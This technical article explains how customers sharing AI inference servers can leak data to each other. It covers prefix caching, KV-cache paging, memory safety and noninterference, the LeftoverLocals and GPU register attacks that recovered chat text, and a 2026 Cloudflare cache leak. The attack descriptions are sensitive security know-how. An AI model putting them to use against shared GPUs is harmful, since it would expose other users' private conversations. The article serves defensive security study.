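# Isolation between customers in shared AI inference: leaks that memory-safe code does not prevent

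## How customers share one inference server, and what memory safety leaves open

A large language model takes a prompt, cut into tokens (words or parts of words), and produces an answer one token at a time. Running a finished model is called inference. Companies that sell inference run it on GPUs, processors that carry out many calculations in parallel. Customers who pay by the token share these GPUs, mainly because the models are so large. GLM 5.2, an open model that the network company Cloudflare runs for its customers, takes up 705 GB in 8-bit form. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* describes compressing it to 421 GB, spread over eight GPUs. A separate copy for each customer would cost far too much, so one copy serves many customers, and their requests pass through the same memory.

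Security engineers call each customer sharing a server a tenant. The serving engine is the software that schedules the tenants' requests and manages the GPU's memory; vLLM and SGLang are two widely used open-source engines. Isolation means that no tenant can learn anything about another's requests by using the service. Writing the engine in a memory-safe language prevents the invalid memory reads behind many well-known data leaks, but information can still leak between tenants in several other ways. These are easiest to find by following a request through the engine.

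### One request, from arrival to release

The request first waits in a queue. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced vLLM, which serves requests in order of arrival. When memory runs short, vLLM suspends the latest arrivals first, and either copies their data to CPU memory or discards it and recomputes it later. Tenants share the queue and the scheduler, so one tenant's wait depends on what the others have sent. In *Powering the agents*, which announced large models on Cloudflare's Workers AI service, Chen, Flansburg and colleagues tell customers that anyone who pays by the token has to contend with other people's traffic.

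The next step is prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt in parallel. In each layer, it computes three lists of numbers for every token, called the query, the key and the value. The attention mechanism scores a token's query against the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. Attention for later tokens uses the same keys and values, so the engine stores them in the KV cache. Prefill ends when the model produces the first token of the answer. Any client can measure the delay up to that point, called time to first token (TTFT). *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) notes that TTFT consists mostly of queueing and prefill.

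Engines avoid much of this work by prefix caching. Many prompts begin with the same instructions or the same earlier conversation, so the engine checks whether it already holds keys and values for the opening of a new prompt, and runs prefill only on the rest. A token's keys and values depend on every token before it, so the engine can reuse them only where the new prompt is identical to an earlier sequence from the first token onward. vLLM's documentation page *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains that the engine computes a hash, a short fingerprint, from each stretch of tokens together with the hash of everything before it, and looks up the result in a table. SGLang instead uses a search tree, which *SGLang* (2023) describes as keeping the keys and values of both prompts and answers after a request has finished. Unless the operator separates tenants, they share the table or tree and the stored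 keys and values, so an earlier request from any tenant may speed up a new one.

Kwon and colleagues calculated that in OPT-13B, a mid-sized model of the time, one token's keys and values take 800 KB, and a full sequence of 2,048 tokens about 1.6 GB. Earlier engines reserved one unbroken stretch of memory for the longest text a request might reach, and in the systems that Kwon and colleagues measured, only 20.4% to 38.2% of the KV cache memory held token data. To reduce this waste, their engine, vLLM, borrows paging from operating systems. At start-up it takes one large pool of GPU memory and divides it into pages of equal size, which it calls "blocks". It then keeps a table for each request that lists which pages hold its tokens. For example, if a page holds four tokens, a prompt of seven tokens needs two pages, which might be pages 7 and 1. The next token fills the last slot in page 1,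 and the one after that goes into another free page, such as page 3. The neighbouring pages can belong to other tenants. The July survey *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (2026) still gives paged allocation and tree-based prefix sharing as leading examples of how engines allocate and reuse the cache.

During decode, the model generates the rest of the answer token by token, and the engine processes requests from different tenants together. Each step requires the GPU to read the model's weights from memory, so the engine reads them once for a whole batch of requests. After every step, finished requests leave the batch and waiting ones join. vLLM joins the tokens due in a step, from all requests in the batch, into one sequence and feeds it to the model. In a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all these models, most operations process each token separately. Attention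 combines information across tokens, and the page tables determine which request's keys and values it uses for each answer. Cloudflare writes that hundreds of requests read and write pages of the same physical KV cache, that everything depends on exact bookkeeping, and that at its volumes "even a one-in-a-billion mistake would show up regularly".

When the answer is complete, the engine releases the pages. Each page has a count of the requests using it, and when the count reaches zero, the page joins a queue of free pages. It stays in the prefix cache while queued, in case a later prompt matches it. When the engine needs the space, it takes the page from the head of the queue, deletes its index entry and resets its hash. None of these documented steps overwrites the keys and values, which remain in GPU memory as residual data until the next request's data replaces them.

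### What memory safety guarantees

A program is memory-safe if it only reads and writes properly initialised objects that it has allocated, has not yet freed and is entitled to use. In C, the programmer has to ensure this. Python, Java and most of Rust enforce it through the compiler or through checks while the program runs. This enforcement prevents flaws like Heartbleed, in which code in the encryption library OpenSSL read past the end of a harmless buffer and returned whatever lay beyond it, including secrets from unrelated parts of the program.

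*The Meaning of Memory Safety* (Azevedo de Amorim, Hriţcu and Pierce, 2017) defines a small language in which an invalid access stops the program with an error, no program can fabricate a pointer (a reference to a place in memory), and every newly allocated block starts out filled with zeros. It then proves, with a machine-checked proof, that code in this language can neither affect nor learn anything about memory it has no pointers to. Replacing the contents of unreachable memory doesn't change the code's behavior, apart from the internal names it gives to new blocks.

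The theorem holds even for malicious code written in the language, but it protects only memory that the code cannot reach. A serving engine is one program that has to reach every tenant's pages to do its work, so the theorem does not separate one tenant's pages from another's within the same engine.

### Where the guarantee stops

Memory safety covers only the program written in the safe language. An attacker who can run code on the same GPU can write it in any language, and then only the hardware, the driver and the operating system can keep it from reading other programs' data. If these do not clear memory between users, even a program with no bugs can leak its data. In the LeftoverLocals attack, the attacker's program reads what another program left in uncleared GPU local memory, the small, fast memory that a group of threads shares.

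Memory safety also doesn't separate tenants within a pool of memory that an application divides up itself. The language treats vLLM's page pool as a single object, which the engine allocates once and keeps. Zeroing memory on allocation therefore helps only at start-up, because reassigning a page from one tenant to the next doesn't count as an allocation. Kwon and colleagues wrote vLLM's scheduler and page manager in Python, and the GPU code receives only a list of page numbers for each request. If the Python code lists page 7 instead of page 3, the GPU code reads page 7, which is within bounds and holds well-formed numbers. If that page belongs to another tenant, that tenant's conversation feeds into the answer, even though neither the Python code nor the GPU code has broken any rule of memory safety.

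Data can also leak between customers without a wrong page number. According to vLLM's documentation, a weak hash function could give two different prefixes the same fingerprint, and such a collision could leak private information between tenants. Since version 0.11, vLLM has defaulted to SHA-256, a cryptographic hash that makes collisions a negligible risk. In March 2026, RustSec, a database of flaws in Rust libraries, published an advisory on lz4_flex, a decompression library. Invalid input could make it reveal uninitialised memory or the contents of a reused output buffer. Reading the old contents of a reused buffer breaks no rule of memory safety, because the buffer is live and initialised.

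The best-known leak of this type in an AI service came from a database client library, not a GPU. In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own sidebar. OpenAI took the service offline and published an account of the cause. Its Python server kept user information in Redis, a fast data store, and accessed it through an open-source Python library, redis-py. The library kept a pool of connections and reused them across requests. Each connection worked as a pair of queues. The caller put a query on one queue, took the reply off the other, and returned the connection to the pool. If something cancelled the request after the caller had sent the query but before it had taken the reply, the reply stayed in the queue, and the next caller to use that connection could receive it.

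Usually the stray answer was of the wrong type and the request failed with an error. Sometimes it was of the type the caller expected, so it looked valid even though it belonged to someone else. The incident began at 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, when OpenAI introduced a server change that caused a spike in cancelled requests. The bug exposed chat titles and possibly the first message of a new conversation. According to OpenAI, it may also have exposed the billing details of 1.2% of the Plus subscribers who used ChatGPT within a particular nine-hour period. These details included names, email and payment addresses, card types, expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI believed that the number of people whose data actually reached a stranger was extremely low.

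Python's safety checks did not catch this because every object was live and well formed, and the type check passed because one user's record has the same type as another's. The application defines which user owns the data in an object, so the application has to check ownership. OpenAI patched the library and added a check that the data returned from the cache belongs to the user who requested it.

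The memory-safety theorem of Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues relates a program's starting state to its final state, but does not cover how long the program takes. They concede that, strictly speaking, no real system has the security properties they prove, partly because real systems also interact with users through time and other side channels. This gap is large in a serving engine, where a prompt that matches the prefix cache skips most of its prefill and gets its first token sooner. Researchers have recovered other users' prompts by sending guesses and timing the first token.

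### Storage and timing channels, side and covert channels

The vocabulary for such leaks predates AI inference servers. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the program passing that data to the program's owner. Blocking shared files is not enough. The program can signal one bit by opening or closing a file it is only allowed to read, while an accomplice tries to open the same file for writing and sees whether the system refuses. The program can also vary its load on the machine, and the accomplice can observe the changes in speed. Lampson suggested that even the bill for the service could carry a message.

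*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) restates the traditional test for sorting leaks, which is whether exploiting one requires measuring when things happen. A storage channel passes information in values that a program can read, such as a stale cache page, a misdirected Redis reply or Lampson's file lock, while a timing channel passes it in how long something takes. Storage channels are easier to deal with because a designer can in principle list every value a program can read, whereas almost anything that shares hardware can change how fast something else runs.

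In *Time Protection*, Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) distinguish side channels, where a victim leaks information by working normally, from covert channels in the narrow sense, where sender and receiver cooperate. (Lampson, who coined the term "covert channel", used it more narrowly still, excluding storage.) Customers of an inference service should worry about side channels, since two tenants who want to exchange secrets can email each other. For the same reason, Ge and colleagues accept that covert channels between virtual machines in a public cloud are impossible to prevent. They still measure covert channels because a cooperating sender shows the most that a channel can carry, and because an attacker may later find a way to use the same mechanism against a victim who is not cooperating.

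### Noninterference

All these leaks violate a single requirement, which Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, called noninterference. Take a tenant H, whose data needs protection, and a tenant L, who must not learn it; the letters come from the "high" and "low" of military classification. H does not interfere with L if nothing H does has any effect on what L can observe. As a formula:

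$$\mathrm{obs}_L(w) = \mathrm{obs}_L(\mathrm{purge}_H(w)) \quad \text{for every input sequence } w$$

Here $w$ is any sequence of inputs from both tenants, in order, and $\mathrm{purge}_H(w)$ is the same sequence with H's inputs deleted. $\mathrm{obs}_L$ is everything L observes when the system processes the sequence from its initial state. Rushby (1992) uses the name "purge" in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* and describes L as an experimenter who submits an input, looks at the output, and tries to tell whether H was ever there. If some sequence lets L tell the difference, information has flowed from H to L.

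The formula must hold for every sequence, so one counterexample refutes it, and only a proof can establish it, however many tests pass. Such proofs exist for real systems, including the seL4 operating-system kernel. The formula covers only one direction, so full isolation on a shared server requires it to hold with each tenant in turn as L and all the others together as H.

Which leaks the definition covers then depends on what $\mathrm{obs}_L$ includes. Goguen and Meseguer assume that their output function contains all the information the system gives its users. They note that users can presumably also learn things outside the system, but they don't consider those.

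### A toy server

A simple example shows the effect of that choice. A server written in a memory-safe language keeps one dictionary of past prompts and answers, which all tenants share. When a prompt $p$ arrives that is already in the dictionary, the server returns the stored answer after 0.1 seconds. Otherwise it runs the model, which takes 2 seconds, then stores and returns the answer $f(p)$. We assume that the answer depends only on the prompt, that the dictionary never fills up, and that nobody has to queue.

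Suppose first that L observes only answers. The dictionary starts empty, and the server only ever stores $f(p)$ under $p$, so every entry is correct. L's prompt $p$ therefore gets the answer $f(p)$, from the dictionary or from the model, whatever H has asked before. Since L's answers depend only on L's own prompts, which purging leaves in place, the two sides of the formula are equal for every $w$, and the server satisfies noninterference.

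Now let L observe response times as well, and let both tenants send the same prompt $p$, say a question about a particular merger.

| Input sequence | L's answer | L's response time |
|---|---|---|
| H sends $p$, then L sends $p$ | $f(p)$ | 0.1 seconds |
| H's input removed: L sends $p$ | $f(p)$ | 2 seconds |

The last column differs, so the formula fails, and L has learned that H asked about the merger. The code and its memory accesses are the same in both cases. A proof for the answers-only version would be correct, but it would not protect against a tenant who can measure time.

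A timing channel can become a storage channel just as easily. According to Chen and colleagues, Workers AI now reports how many of a request's tokens came from the cache and charges less for them. If the toy server's replies included such a count, L would no longer need to time them, because the count would reveal H's earlier request, much as Lampson's bill would. The count leaks information between tenants only if they share cache entries. With a separate dictionary for each tenant, the toy server satisfies the formula again, even with times and counts included, since only L's own earlier requests can make L's prompt a hit. The model must then compute the same answer again for each tenant who asks.

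Real engines also break the toy server's simplifying assumptions. Requests queue, so H's load can slow L down even when their caches are separate, and with some models and GPU code, the other requests in a batch can change the answer to a request. People who prove noninterference for real systems have to decide which of these effects count as observations, and they decide differently. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues compared the definitions used for a range of formally verified systems and found that they differed, often in small ways that make it harder to tell what each proof means for security. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) points out that the seL4 verification did not model time, so its theorem does not cover what users could learn from timing, as with the toy server whose users see only answers.

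## LeftoverLocals: reading another program's data from uncleared GPU memory

LeftoverLocals, a leak from uncleared GPU local memory, is a simple example of a storage channel. In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), working at the security company Trail of Bits, showed that GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm leaked data this way, and that a program could use the leak to follow another user's chat with a language model on the same GPU. The flaw is listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2023-4969.

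### What local memory holds

A GPU has many compute units, each with its own simple cores and local memory, typically 16 to 64 KB. All the units share a much larger and slower global memory, where a serving engine keeps the model's weights and the KV cache. Programmers call a program that runs on the GPU a kernel, which is unrelated to an operating-system kernel. Running a language model launches a long series of short kernels, for example one for each layer.

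Local memory is a cache that the kernel manages itself. To multiply two large matrices, a kernel cuts them into small tiles. A group of threads copies one tile of each matrix from global into local memory, multiplies the two, adds the result to a running total and fetches the next pair. Each copied number is used in many multiplications, which avoids repeated slow reads from global memory. In a language model, one matrix usually holds weights and the other holds numbers that the model has computed from the user's text. Fast attention kernels handle blocks of queries, keys and values similarly. When a kernel ends, local memory still contains the last tiles it loaded, some of which derive from the user's conversation.

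GPUs generally run one kernel to completion before starting the next, because stopping a kernel halfway has high overhead and most kernels are short. The next kernel may belong to a different process. It receives local memory on the same compute unit, but allocation only reserves the space. Although programs cannot rely on local memory keeping its values after a kernel ends, the vulnerable GPUs did not reliably erase them.

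### The listener and the writer

Sorensen and Khlaaf wrote two small programs to detect the leak, called the writer and the listener. The writer launches a kernel that fills all of local memory with a known value, such as 123. The listener launches a kernel that declares an array as large as local memory, never writes to it, and copies its contents into global memory, where the listener's CPU code can search for 123. Both programs launch their kernels repeatedly. On a server, they can run as different users or in different Docker containers, which normally keep programs apart. On a phone, they can be two apps. If the listener reliably finds the writer's value, the GPU is vulnerable. The listener's kernel can be less than ten lines long and typically needs no special privileges.

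Sorensen and Khlaaf ran the test through three common programming interfaces: Metal on Apple devices, and Vulkan and OpenCL elsewhere.

| GPU maker | Devices | Interface | What the listener read |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | Radeon RX 7900 XT, Radeon RX 6700 XT, Ryzen 7 5700G | Vulkan; also OpenCL on the 7900 XT | The writer's values |
| Apple | iPhone 12 Pro, iPad Air (3rd generation), MacBook Air (M2) | Metal | The writer's values |
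| Qualcomm | Two phones, with Snapdragon 835 and Snapdragon 8 Gen 2 chips | Vulkan | The writer's values |
| Arm | Three Mali GPUs in phones and a tablet | Vulkan | Other non-zero values |
| Nvidia | GeForce RTX 4070 | Vulkan, OpenCL | Only zeros |
| Intel | A NUC mini-PC | Vulkan, OpenCL | Only zeros |
| Imagination | PowerVR GE8320 in a Motorola phone | Vulkan | Only zeros |

Arm's engineers reviewed the non-zero values and concluded that they did not come from another process. The zeros are weaker evidence than the leaks, because a maker's other products may leak even if the tested device did not. Google, for example, later found the leak on other Imagination GPUs. The Nvidia result also comes from a single card, although Nvidia separately confirmed that its devices were not vulnerable.

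### Reconstructing a chat answer

In the attack on a language model, the victim chatted with wizardLM-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, through llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models on one's own hardware. The GPU, a Radeon RX 7900 XT, has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each, so one launch of the listener can collect about 5.5 MB. The model has about 33 layers, so a listener that runs once after each layer collects about 181 MB per query (33 × 5.5 MB), according to *LeftoverLocals* (2024), Trail of Bits' own account.

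The attacker first has to find out which model the victim is running. About half of the data stolen from each layer is weights, totaling around 80 MB over a full pass through the model. The attacker compares these weights with those of models anyone can download, which works only if the victim uses a published model. Sorensen and Khlaaf assumed this comparison would be straightforward and built the rest of the attack on it.

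The attacker then targets the model's last layer, which multiplies a large weight matrix $W$ by a vector $x$. The product $Wx$ contains a score for every token the model could produce next. The matrix takes up about 128 MB, far more than local memory can hold, but the attacker already has a copy from the published model. The vector takes up only about 4 KB, and a fast kernel keeps all of it in local memory for repeated use, where the listener finds it. To recognise the vector among the other leftovers, the attacker looks for 4 KB of floating-point numbers with zeros on either side. In the tests, data matching this pattern came from the last layer nearly every time. Multiplying the stolen vector by the public matrix gives the scores and hence the token. Repeating this for each token reproduces the answer as the victim receives it.

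The copy contained several types of error. It repeated a token when the listener ran twice before the model had computed the next one, and skipped a token when the listener ran too late. Sometimes the attacker mistook other data for the last layer's input and printed a junk token. Sometimes the stolen vector was slightly corrupted and produced a word with a related meaning, such as "Facebook" in place of the name of something similar. Sorensen and Khlaaf describe the result as high fidelity and more than sufficient to uncover the response, but give no error rate.

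They also changed the victim's software. The version of llama.cpp they attacked kept only partial results in local memory during this last multiplication, not the whole input vector, so they replaced its multiplication kernel with their own, which follows the usual advice for fast GPU code. They say a more complicated calculation would have worked against the original. The experiment therefore demonstrates the leak and the recovery of text from a well-optimised engine, but not recovery from llama.cpp exactly as users ran it at the time.

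### Why a safe language would not protect the victim

Rewriting llama.cpp and all its GPU kernels in a memory-safe language would not stop the attack, because the attacker's kernel reads the leftover data. The victim only writes its own data to its own memory, which every safe language allows.

In the small language of Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues, every new block of memory starts filled with zeros. That rule would stop the listener only if the listener's own program had to follow it. Browsers enforce such a rule on every GPU kernel that a web page runs through WebGPU, by initialising local memory and adding bounds checks before the kernel runs. Trail of Bits wrote a WebGPU version of the listener, and it read only zeros, even on GPUs that leaked through other interfaces. But the checks slow kernels down considerably, and a bug in the GPU's compiler might let an attacker get around them.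 For these reasons Trail of Bits argued for a fix at a lower level, such as the driver.

The attack also leaves hardly any trace. Reading uninitialised local memory is undefined behaviour, which means the language standard does not specify the result, but GPUs neither check for it nor log it. The listener can run constantly without noticeably slowing the victim by using few threads and little memory.

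### Why clearing memory is harder than it looks

The victim can protect itself by having each kernel overwrite its local memory with zeros just before it ends. GPUs usually switch between programs only when a kernel ends, so the data is gone before the attacker's program can read it. However, the compiler may remove these writes to save time. An optimising compiler may make any change that preserves the program's results, and writing zeros to memory that the kernel will never read again does not affect those results. The behaviour that the compiler has to preserve does not include what another program could later find in memory, just as what the first users of the toy server could observe did not include response times.

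A programmer can prevent the deletion by declaring the memory "volatile", which instructs the compiler to keep every access. (The listener needs the same declaration, because a compiler could otherwise remove its reads.) But it is hard to check that the compiler has kept the writes, because the GPU's binary code is typically not stored as a separate file and few tools exist for analysing it. Many kernels also come from libraries that the application's developers did not write. In the llama.cpp experiment, most of the matrix multiplication came from a library called CLBlast. Anyone clearing memory in source code has to find every kernel that uses local memory, change it, and repeat the check when the library or the compiler changes.

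A driver can clear local memory for all programs at once. Mesa, a collection of open-source graphics drivers, already did this on AMD GPUs after a kernel had run, but it used a second kernel to overwrite the memory, and another program's kernel could enter the queue between the two. An attacker's listener in that gap would read everything before the wipe. The Radeon RX 7900 XT leaked in the tests with Mesa installed. Sorensen and Khlaaf conclude that the computation and the wipe must form a single step that no other kernel can interrupt. Their tests suggest that Nvidia and Intel GPUs already clear local memory between kernels, so the overhead does not seem prohibitive.

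### What the vendors did

Trail of Bits reported the flaw in September 2023 to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, and gave the vendors 125 days before publication on 16 January 2024. On 13 January, Apple confirmed that its A17 and M3 processors contained fixes. Trail of Bits had just retested some older devices and found that an iPad Air with an A12 chip no longer leaked but a MacBook Air with an M2 chip still did. Qualcomm had released a firmware patch for some of its devices. Imagination had included a fix in a December 2023 driver release for customers, and Google was shipping protections for AMD and Qualcomm GPUs in ChromeOS.

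AMD had no fix at publication. Its devices remained vulnerable while it looked into possible mitigations. In May 2024 it began rolling out driver updates with a new operating mode. According to *GPU Memory Leaks*, AMD's security bulletin on the flaw, the mode prevents processes from running on the GPU in parallel and clears registers between them. AMD's description does not mention clearing local memory, although AMD offers the mode as its remedy for CVE-2023-4969.

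The mode is off until an administrator switches it on. AMD explains what the slowdown depends on but gives no percentage. Most of it comes from making processes take turns, so it grows with the number of processes that would otherwise have run side by side. Clearing the registers adds a smaller delay. An operator who runs a single program on each GPU would see little slowdown and little benefit. The slowdown mainly affects operators who share a GPU among several programs, who also have the most reason to use the mode.

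The updates took a long time to reach all of AMD's products. The MI300X, a data-centre GPU, received a driver update in May 2024, but part of the fix for the MI210 didn't arrive until June 2025. The Windows driver for the RX 7000 series, which includes the card from the experiment, also came out in June 2025, almost 17 months after the disclosure. The most recent evidence on the fix is AMD's bulletin *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, which offers the same mode against a related flaw. When AMD revised the bulletin on 23 February 2026 to add updates for laptop and embedded processors, the mode was still off by default.

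### Who can carry out the attack

An attacker must be able to run a kernel on the victim's GPU while the victim is using it. Ordinary customers of an AI service cannot do this, because they only send text, and the provider's serving engine processes it with its own kernels. LeftoverLocals therefore does not let one API customer read another's conversation, unless the provider also runs untrusted programs on the same GPU. It matters more to people who rent a share of a GPU or work on a server with several users. Trail of Bits observed the leak on Linux servers with multiple users, between Docker containers, and on Windows and Mac desktops.

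The evidence is thinner for large clouds. Trail of Bits thought providers such as Amazon and Microsoft were unlikely to let different customers run kernels on one GPU without partitioning it to separate their local memories, but could not confirm this from outside. Some cloud products do allow sharing. Google's Kubernetes Engine, a service for running containers, could divide one GPU among up to 48 tenants, according to *Whispering Pixels* (Pustelnik, Sass and Seifert, 2024). Whether such sharing leaks data depends on the GPU and its driver, and the Nvidia card in the LeftoverLocals tests did not leak any.

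On phones, the researchers could not run a listener in the background while another app used the GPU. The attack worked only when the two apps were on screen side by side, or when the user quickly switched from one to the other.

### Earlier and later leaks from uncleared GPU memory

Researchers had warned about leftover data on GPUs for more than ten years. In *CUDA Leaks*, Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani (2013) examined two generations of Nvidia GPUs, Fermi and Kepler, and recovered other programs' data from local memory, global memory, and register contents that had overflowed into global memory. Registers are even smaller and faster storage for the numbers each thread is working on. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (2018) lists the conditions for these leaks. To read a victim's local memory, the attacker's process had to run before the victim's process ended. To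 read its global memory, the attacker waited until the victim's process had ended and then allocated the same amount of memory. Either method could recover all the data. In a case study, Di Pietro and colleagues used the global-memory leak to obtain the plaintext and secret key of an encryption program.

They suspected that GPU makers were trading security for speed, since clearing memory after every kernel could slow the scientific computing that the chips were built for. *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016) explains that an operating system also leaves freed memory uncleared for a while, but guarantees that a process reading new memory will find zeros. GPUs manage their own memory and gave no such guarantee. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Stealing Webpages Rendered on Your Browser by Exploiting GPU Vulnerabilities*, found that neither Nvidia's nor AMD's GPUs initialised newly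 allocated pages of memory. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes a similar flaw in Intel's integrated GPUs, which failed to clear registers and local memory when switching between programs. Vendors have since patched many of these flaws. Trail of Bits suggests that the early research on Nvidia's chips may explain why it found no leak on them in 2023.

Nvidia's GPUs had clean local memory, but they still left data in registers. In January 2024, on the same day that Trail of Bits published LeftoverLocals, Pustelnik and colleagues reported that GPUs from Apple, Nvidia and Qualcomm did not clear registers before giving them to a new program. They tested a MacBook Air, an iPhone X, a Samsung phone and a desktop computer with an Nvidia RTX 2070. To measure how fast data could pass, they had two cooperating programs use the registers as a covert channel, and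 reached 413 million bits per second on Apple's GPU and 241 million on Nvidia's.

They then recovered text from GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on the Nvidia card. GPT-2 first looks up a list of 768 numbers for each token and adds another list for the token's position in the text. With 50,257 possible tokens and 1,024 positions, there are only about 51 million possible sums, which anyone with the published model can compute in advance. The attackers took stale register values in runs of 16 and searched the precomputed sums for a match. Identifying each token took 22.5 seconds, and every identification in their experiments was correct. Because this attack targets the model's first step, it can reveal the prompt as well as the answer, whereas the LeftoverLocals demonstration recovered only answers.

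The register attack requires more skill than LeftoverLocals, because compilers did not produce code that reads stale registers and the attackers had to edit the GPU's binary code by hand. The remedies also differ. A kernel on an Apple or Qualcomm GPU can protect itself by setting its registers to zero before it ends. This does not work on Nvidia GPUs, probably because the values leaked there are copies of data that a program has written to memory, and these copies remain after the program clears its registers. The firmware could clear registers whenever it assigns them to a new program, but only the vendor can make that change, because GPUs load only firmware that the vendor has signed. All three vendors reproduced the flaw and told the researchers they were working on fixes.

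Papers from 2025 and 2026 describe more systematic clearing on Nvidia's GPUs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) studies Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which protects data from the server's owner. It reports that the system erases sensitive data from GPU memory before anyone reuses the GPU, which closes the gap that the 2013 attacks used. Ordinary workstations now have a similar protection. In the set-up that *GPUBreach* (2026) attacked, Nvidia's software filled memory with zeros when a program released it.

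Clearing memory on release does not protect data that is still in use. The attackers in *GPUBreach* stole cryptographic keys while the victim was using them. They used Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits in memory chips by rapidly accessing neighbouring rows, to gain access to all of the GPU's memory. The keys stayed there for less than a millisecond, and copying the entire memory took more than ten seconds, so the attackers worked out beforehand which pages the keys usually landed in and watched the amount of free memory to see when the victim had started. Clearing memory also does not stop timing attacks. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) estimated the length of another tenant's prompt from delays in moving memory pages.

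Nvidia's drivers have had other leaks. NVD's *CVE-2026-24198 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a race condition (an error that depends on the exact order of events) that an advanced attacker could use to make the Linux driver leak sensitive memory. The entry does not specify whether that memory contains an earlier user's data.

Drivers and firmware can clear memory only when it passes from one program to another, so none of these fixes would have prevented the 2026 leak at Cloudflare's Workers AI, in which old cache pages inside a serving engine ended up in other customers' answers.

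## The 2026 Workers AI leak: old cache pages in other customers' answers

Between 27 August and 9 September 2026, 155 answers from the language model GLM-5.3 on Cloudflare's Workers AI service contained data from other customers' requests. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026), published on 26 October, attributes the leak to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang, the inference engine. The old data was in KV cache pages inside SGLang's own pool. A customer could therefore read it by sending a long enough prompt, whereas a LeftoverLocals attacker would need to run a program on the GPU.

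### Two memory pools of different sizes

Workers AI runs prefill and decode on separate groups of GPUs because, according to Cloudflare, computing speed usually limits prefill and memory limits decode. The prefill machines send each prompt's keys and values to a decode machine using RDMA (remote direct memory access), which lets one machine's network card write directly into another machine's memory without involving the receiving machine's processor. The decode machine has to reserve pages for the incoming data.

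Each group of machines has its own pool of pages. Cloudflare offered GLM-5.3 with a context window of 1,048,576 tokens, the most text the model can handle in one request. According to Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026), the pool on the prefill machines could hold only 681,280 tokens, about 65% of the window.

Cloudflare's set-up for the previous model, GLM-5.2, suggests how such a gap can arise. Cloudflare ran that model with 4-bit weights for decode and 8-bit weights for prefill, because each format was faster at its stage. The 8-bit weights take up about 88 GB on each GPU, compared with 52 GB for the 4-bit weights, which leaves less space for the cache. With 4-bit weights, the cache had room for around 1.18 million tokens, more than the full window. If Cloudflare kept this arrangement for GLM-5.3, its decode machines could hold a prompt of the maximum length but its prefill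 machines could not. Cloudflare's *Introducing GLM-5.2 on Workers AI* (2026) lists a window of only 262,144 tokens at launch, although the model supports 1,048,576. A 262,144-token prompt would have fitted easily into the pool that later proved too small.

Cloudflare knew about the mismatch before it launched GLM-5.3. It assumed that SGLang would reject any prompt too long for the pool with an error, according to *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (Cornelißen, 2026), which summarizes the reports by Cloudflare and the SGLang team.

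### From a rejected prompt to someone else's text

SGLang did reject these prompts, but the rejected requests carried on through the system. Suppose a customer sends a prompt of 700,000 tokens:

1. The decode machine reserves enough pages for 700,000 tokens. For the sake of speed, SGLang hasn't cleared them, so they still hold earlier requests' keys and values.
2. The prefill engine finds that the prompt exceeds its pool. It marks the request as rejected and replaces the prompt with a placeholder of one token.
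3. A later check looks at whether the request has finished, and ignores whether the engine rejected it. The request passes.
4. Prefill writes one page, for the placeholder.
5. Decode reads all the reserved pages as if they held the customer's prompt.
6. The customer receives a fluent answer with HTTP status 200, the web's code for success.

The attention formula shows how much of such an answer comes from other people. For a new token with query $q$, stored keys $k_1, \dots, k_n$ and stored values $v_1, \dots, v_n$, attention computes:

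$$o = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{s_i}\, v_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{s_i}}, \qquad s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key, and $n$ is 700,000 because the decode machine believes the prompt is that long. Only the first key and value belong to this request, and they describe a placeholder. The other 699,999 are whatever the pages last held. The customer's own prompt contributes nothing, since prefill never processed it. The leftovers are well-formed keys and values from the same model, which is probably why the answers read fluently. (Some models attend to only a selection of earlier tokens, but here they would be selecting from the same leftovers.)

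The figure of 155 is a count of answers, so the number of customers whose data leaked could be higher or lower. Pages for 681,280 tokens can hold the caches of 83 requests of 8,192 tokens each, so one answer could in principle draw on dozens of earlier conversations.

Triggering the bug was also cheap. Cloudflare lists GLM-5.3 at $1.40 per million input tokens, so a prompt just over the limit cost about 95 cents. An attacker could have sent many such prompts but could not have chosen the victim. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone did this on purpose, and the affected requests looked like ordinary long-context work, though a patient attacker's requests might look much the same. The small number of affected answers, about 12 a day, is better evidence that nobody harvested data on a large scale.

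### Why testing did not reveal it

Cloudflare's tests before launch checked HTTP status codes, streaming and speed, but not whether the answers were correct. A request that hit the bug returned the right status code and streamed normally, so it would have passed.

A test that checked only status codes could still have exposed the bug if it had sent a 700,000-token prompt and required an error. Cloudflare expected an error at that length, but its advertised context window was large enough for the prompt, so a tester relying on that window would have accepted a 200 status as correct. Response times could also have hinted at the bug. Cloudflare had measured prefill for GLM-5.2 with 8-bit weights at about 10,160 tokens per second. At that rate, 700,000 tokens take about 69 seconds, while a one-token placeholder takes almost no time. Unless most of the prompt was already in the prefix cache, an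 affected answer should have begun about a minute too early, but speed tests usually check for delays.

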